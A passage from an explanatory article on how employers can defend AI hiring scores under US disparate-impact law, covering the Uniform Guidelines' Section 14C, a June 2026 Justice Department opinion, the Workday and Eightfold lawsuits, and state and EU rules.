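The court also rejected a sharp line between skills that an employer can defend with content evidence and traits that it can't. It accepted content evidence for abilities that are no more abstract than necessary, meaning the most observable abilities that matter in the job. "Explaining a disputed charge" fits this standard well, but "conscientiousness" fits it poorly because the company could describe much more directly what it wants a conscientious agent to do.

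New York lost largely because of its scoring. The city ranked applicants on small score differences and set the pass mark according to how many officers it needed, without showing that those differences meant anything. The same objection applies to many machine scores. If interview scores have a standard deviation of 10 and a reliability of .72, the standard error is about 5.3 points for one score (10 × √0.28) and about 7.5 points for the difference between two applicants' scores. Showing that the questions match the content of the job would not justify inviting an applicant who scored 71 and rejecting one who scored 70.

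A job analysis can also protect an employer. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because White candidates had done better, and the candidates who lost their chance of promotion sued. The Supreme Court found that the city had no strong basis for fearing a disparate-impact suit, partly because the exam was defensible. Its developer had interviewed and observed officers, surveyed them about their tasks and built the questions from the results.

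### What the 1978 Guidelines accept as content evidence

The EEOC, the Departments of Labor and Justice, and the Civil Service Commission jointly adopted the Uniform Guidelines in 1978. The Guidelines use the older vocabulary of criterion-related, content and construct validity. They treat construct validity as evidence that a procedure measures a characteristic that matters for the job.

A validity study normally has to include a job analysis. The main exception is a criterion-related study that predicts something like absenteeism, error rates or length of service, whose importance an employer can show more simply. Content evidence has no such exception, and Section 14C of the Guidelines requires an analysis of the important work behaviours and their relative importance. If a behaviour isn't observable, the analyst should concentrate on the parts of it that are, and on the work that results.

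Under Section 14C, an employer can't defend a procedure based on inferences about mental processes "solely or primarily on the basis of content validity". The section lists intelligence, aptitude, personality, common sense, judgment, leadership and spatial ability as examples of traits for which a content strategy is inappropriate. The same applies to knowledge and skills that employees will learn on the job, so the telephone company was right to leave its refund rules out of the test plan.

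This creates a problem even for the written complaint test. If the company describes it as a test of judgment or patience, it claims to measure something on the list or very close to it. The company has a stronger case if it says the items sample how agents respond to common complaints. Under the Guidelines, content evidence is stronger the more closely a test resembles the work. Choosing a written reply differs from talking to an angry caller, and a role-play would be closer.

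Section 14C is stricter than most psychologists would be today, but it addresses a weakness in reasoning from a job to a test, because experts have to infer traits such as conscientiousness rather than observe them.

### A conscientiousness score from speech

Suppose a vendor sells the telephone company a conscientiousness score based on the pitch, pauses and wording of interview answers, and the score produces adverse impact. The job analysis shows that agents must record calls accurately and keep promises to ring customers back. That is a good reason to look for conscientious people, but it can't be the main defence of the score under section 14C, because the score infers personality from behaviour that isn't part of the job.

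Renaming the score "accuracy in recording calls" wouldn't help, since an answer about a past customer contains no call records. If the company needs accurate records, it can play applicants a recorded call and have them write the entry. Experts could compare that exercise directly with the job.

To keep the speech score, the company would need a criterion-related study showing that the score predicts important parts of an agent's work. Under the Guidelines, the relation should generally be statistically significant at the 5% level. With thirty agents, the observed correlation would have to be about .36 or more, which is higher than most hiring procedures achieve. The company could instead rely on another employer's study if job analyses showed that both groups of workers perform substantially the same major work behaviours. Under the Guidelines, a vendor's reputation, promotional material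 and testimonials cannot substitute for evidence.

A defence based on construct validity would take even more work. The company would have to show that the score measures conscientiousness and that conscientiousness, measured this way, relates to what agents do at work. The models that Hickman and colleagues trained on self-reports barely predicted conscientiousness, so a developer would need much better results before the second requirement mattered.

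Speech also raises a separate problem under the Americans with Disabilities Act, which requires employers to choose and administer tests so that the results reflect the ability being tested rather than an applicant's impaired speech, hearing or movement, unless the test is meant to measure those skills. If a stammer lengthens an applicant's pauses and the model treats pauses as a sign of carelessness, the employer wouldn't rebut that person's claim by showing that the two are correlated across all applicants.

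### The opinion of 9 June 2026

Federal agencies had begun pulling back from disparate-impact cases before the Justice Department issued its opinion. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told agencies to give these cases low priority. In September the EEOC told its staff to close all investigations of such claims. That November a judge held that a former Amazon driver had no standing to challenge the EEOC's closure of her case. The judge suggested that she sue Amazon directly, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood point out in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*.

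The EEOC's chair then asked the Office of Legal Counsel whether disparate-impact liability was constitutional as the agency applied it. The Office answered that it was not. It reasoned that employers liable for unequal results will manage those results by race, for example by discarding a good test or hiring to a quota, and that the government may not pressure private companies to discriminate by race because it may not do so itself. The Office read the statute narrowly, as a tool for exposing practices that probably hide intentional discrimination, to avoid finding it unconstitutional.

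That reading changes what each side has to show:

| Issue | Title VII and earlier cases | The June 2026 opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Cause of the group difference | The applicant identifies the practice responsible | The same, with specific facts from the first complaint onwards |
| Job-relatedness | The employer has to demonstrate it | Presumed for aptitude tests, knowledge tests, background checks and similar requirements; the practice need only be a reasonable way to serve a valid purpose |
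| Alternative practice | Equally effective, with less impact | Equally effective on cost and other burdens too; a debatable case is not enough |

The Office of Legal Counsel objects to the Guidelines' validation rules partly because they are so detailed. It counts 34 essential items of documentation for a criterion-related validity study, 19 for content validity and 25 for construct validity. It cites law professor Gail Heriot, who calls the requirements incomprehensible to a typical employer and mentions a popular 192-page guide to them. The Office argues that expensive studies lead to expensive litigation over whether the studies were good enough, and discourage employers from trying new methods. Although the Guidelines formally require validation only where there is adverse impact, the Office argues that employers won't know whether they have any until they check, and that nearly every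 practice affects some group.

Some of this criticism is fair. An employer with six agents can't run a criterion-related study, and the Guidelines' vocabulary is almost fifty years old. But the Office also cites the duty to report statistical corrections for unreliability and restricted range as an example of excessive detail, and a buyer needs this information to compare one vendor's correlations with another's.

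### Objections to the opinion

The list of presumptively job-related requirements includes aptitude tests and high-school graduation, which are very close to the two requirements the Supreme Court struck down in *Griggs*. The Office answers that *Griggs* involved a serious risk of hidden intent, because Duke Power had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect. That history is accurate, but the Court ruled against the company even though it accepted the finding that the company had no discriminatory intent.

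The text of the statute is also a difficulty. In 1991 Congress required the employer to "demonstrate" job-relatedness and defined the word to include the burden of persuading the court. A presumption in the employer's favour comes close to reversing that burden. For alternative practices, Congress adopted the law as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before the Supreme Court decided *Wards Cove*, but the Office relies on *Wards Cove* for the rule that an alternative must match the original on cost. The Office's defenders can reply that four justices had already used the same language in 1988.

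The Office's best support is a more recent case, *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court narrowed a part of the Voting Rights Act that had also covered discriminatory results. That part now applies only when circumstances strongly suggest intentional discrimination. The Court may be willing to read Title VII the same way, but it has not yet done so, and the Voting Rights Act doesn't contain Title VII's explicit division of burdens.

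Under the opinion's approach, an applicant must prove that an alternative would be equally effective, but an employer that never had to validate its model may not know how effective the model is. The applicant would then have nothing to compare the alternative with. If the employer voluntarily switched to another model because it had a smaller racial gap, the Office's reasoning could expose the employer to a claim of intentional discrimination.

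Under section 14C, the company needs data linking the conscientiousness score to the job, but under the opinion, it may be enough that employers reasonably want conscientious workers. An applicant could still argue that speech pauses have no plausible connection with conscientiousness, but under the opinion the company would not have to produce a study first.

### What still binds employers and courts

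The Justice Department announced that businesses could use aptitude tests and similar practices without fear of violating Title VII merely because groups had different results. Its opinion guides federal agencies but doesn't bind judges, and the statute, *Griggs* and *Albemarle* remain in force, so a company would be unwise to rely on the opinion in a private lawsuit. Maatman and colleagues, who represent employers, advise companies to keep auditing for disparate impact because applicants can still sue after the EEOC closes their cases. The opinion also expressly does not address age discrimination, and the ADA has its own rule on tests that screen out people with disabilities.

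The Guidelines themselves are in a weaker position. In 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, which succeeded the Civil Service Commission and sets rules for federal hiring, removed references to the Guidelines from those rules. This change affects federal agencies as employers, not private companies. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC sent the White House a proposal to rescind the Guidelines, which was under review in October 2026. *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* (Colvin, 2026) reports that the commission voted that same month to withdraw its 2012 advice on applicants with criminal records. The Guidelines remain in place until the EEOC issues a final withdrawal.

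Even a final withdrawal of the Guidelines would leave much of their content in place. Courts have never had to follow them, and the court in *Guardians* treated them as expert opinion that deserves both respect and caution. The five requirements in that case are now judicial precedent, which the EEOC can't rescind. Professional guidance, including SIOP's recommendations on AI-based assessments, is also independent of the agency. Employers would lose a federal checklist and some confidence about what a court will accept. Campion's view that learned predictors can meet legal standards depends on employers producing good evidence, and judges in different courts may now disagree more about how much is enough.

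### Mobley v. Workday

The best-known case about hiring software has not yet reached these issues. Workday sells recruitment software, including a feature that estimates how well an applicant's skills match a job. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in 2023 after he was rejected more than 100 times, often within minutes of applying. According to court filings cited in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026), employers rejected about 1.1 billion applications using Workday's tools during the relevant period.

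The EEOC once supported Mobley. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* notes that the agency relied on its guidance about algorithms and adverse impact, which it later deleted. According to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), the agency had never itself sued over an employer's use of AI, even before the 2025 executive order, so this law is developing mostly through private lawsuits.

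In 2025 the court provisionally allowed the age claims to proceed as a collective action, which lets other applicants over 40 join. Several rulings followed in 2026:

| Date | Ruling |
|---|---|
| 29 May | Workday need not hand over its bias-testing data or its customers' applicant data, but must produce its own workforce reports |
| 22 June | Claims under California law may proceed, along with a claim that the software uses signs of illness, such as medical leave, to screen people out |
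| 6 July | Workday may not appeal immediately against the ruling that allows applicants to bring disparate-impact claims under the age discrimination law |

None of these rulings decides whether Workday's scores are job-related. Workday says its technology "looks only at job qualifications", according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). To test this claim about content relevance, a court would need to know which features the software scores and how they relate to each employer's jobs. The label "job qualifications" isn't enough, because a recruiter might regard a gap in someone's employment history as information about qualifications, while the plaintiffs argue that it can stand in for illness.

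The ruling on bias tests makes the evidence harder to obtain. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* that lawyer-client privilege covered the tests because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Mentioning the tests in a public fact sheet did not waive the privilege. However, if Workday relied on a validity study in its defence, it generally couldn't withhold that study from the other side. Even a published bias test would compare groups without showing that high scorers do better work.

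The employers may hold the data that matter most. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) attributes the ruling on applicant data largely to Workday's contracts, under which each customer owns its records. Plaintiffs may have to subpoena employers one by one. An employer that buys such a tool should therefore make sure its contract gives it access to the tool's scores and the vendor's tests, or it may have to defend a model it can't examine. In the latest ruling on the timeline in Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, the court refused in July to allow an early appeal.

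### Kistler v. Eightfold

Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued another vendor, Eightfold, in January 2026 under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which regulates companies that compile reports on consumers. According to National Law Review's *AI Hiring Under Fire* (2026), they allege that Eightfold gathered personal data and scored applicants from zero to five without the required disclosures. They do not claim that the algorithm was biased. They argue that applicants should be able to see and correct the information about them, which Fortune (2026) compares to the rules for credit scores.

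The case is now in federal court in California. Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) reports that the software allegedly labelled applicants with terms such as "team player" and "introvert". Under section 14C an employer couldn't defend such personality labels mainly with content evidence, but the plaintiffs can win without raising that point. Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case in April. According to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026), the company argues that the Act doesn't cover software that analyses applicants' information for an employer's internal use. In 2024 the federal consumer finance agency took a view closer to the plaintiffs', but it withdrew that guidance in May 2025.

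The case has not tested validity evidence, and the plaintiffs might be able to win without it. The Act deals with the accuracy of information and people's right to dispute errors. If Eightfold wrongly recorded that an applicant left a call-centre job after two months instead of two years, a right to see the file would let her correct the error. It wouldn't necessarily let her object that length of stay has too much weight in the score, or that the score doesn't predict performance.

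### City, state and European rules

Other governments regulate hiring software directly, and they require quite different kinds of proof:

| Rule | What it requires | Evidence that the score fits the job | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | A yearly independent audit of selection or scoring rates by sex and race, a public summary and notice to applicants | None | Enforcement since July 2023 |
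| California regulations on automated decisions | A defence of job-relatedness and business necessity if a system has a disparate impact; four years of records | Yes, where there is an impact | In force since 1 October 2025 |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Mainly notice and disclosure | None among its main duties | From 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Risk management, suitable data, documentation, stated accuracy and human oversight | Accuracy for the intended purpose, but no job analysis | Originally from 2 August 2026; the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025 |

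A program that gave applicants random scores would normally do very well in a New York City audit, because every group would pass at about the same rate. The city's law doesn't set a minimum ratio between groups' pass rates, so an employer can publish a poor result and continue using the tool. An audit can be useful evidence for the first step of a Title VII case, but not for the second, where the employer must show that the tool is job-related and consistent with business necessity.

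Even as a check on group differences, an audit can mislead if it combines different jobs. In this invented example, Group B does worse in both jobs, but the combined figures look almost equal because more of its members applied for the job that was easier to get:

| | Call-centre jobs | Technician jobs | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50 of 100 pass (50%) | 40 of 200 pass (20%) | 90 of 300 pass (30%) |
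| Group B | 70 of 200 pass (35%) | 14 of 100 pass (14%) | 84 of 300 pass (28%) |
| Group B's rate as a share of Group A's | 70% | 70% | 93% |

Sellers mentions a similar warning from Stanford University research that a tool can pass an audit overall and still systematically screen out some groups, including Black applicants.

California comes closest to the traditional federal approach. According to the law firm Holland & Hart, the state's rules require job-relatedness and business necessity for automated decisions with a disparate impact, and vendors may count as employers' agents. The rules also state that systems analysing tone of voice or facial expression may discriminate, for example against people with disabilities. California's employment regulations have long adopted the Uniform Guidelines by reference, so a federal withdrawal would probably not end their influence there. Section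 14C could still matter for the telephone company's applicants in California after it has disappeared from federal rules.

Colorado, by contrast, has replaced its earlier AI law, which would have required risk management programmes and yearly impact assessments. According to the law firm Epstein Becker Green, the new law, which the governor signed in May 2026, drops both and requires notice and disclosure instead. The state's labour department published draft rules in August.

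The EU AI Act classifies systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. Providers must use relevant and sufficiently representative data and state how accurate their systems are. Employers must monitor the systems and tell applicants about them. These duties would produce documents that an American plaintiff might struggle to get. But a provider could meet the accuracy duty with a model whose stated purpose is only to reproduce recruiters' ratings.

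Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited systems that infer people's emotions at work from biometric data such as the voice or face, except for medical or safety reasons, and the Commission's guidance applies this to recruitment. Scoring conscientiousness doesn't necessarily involve inferring emotion, but a vendor that derives "composure" from signs of anger or nervousness in the voice would violate the prohibition or come close to it. The Act's duties for other hiring systems may start much later, because the Commission has proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest.
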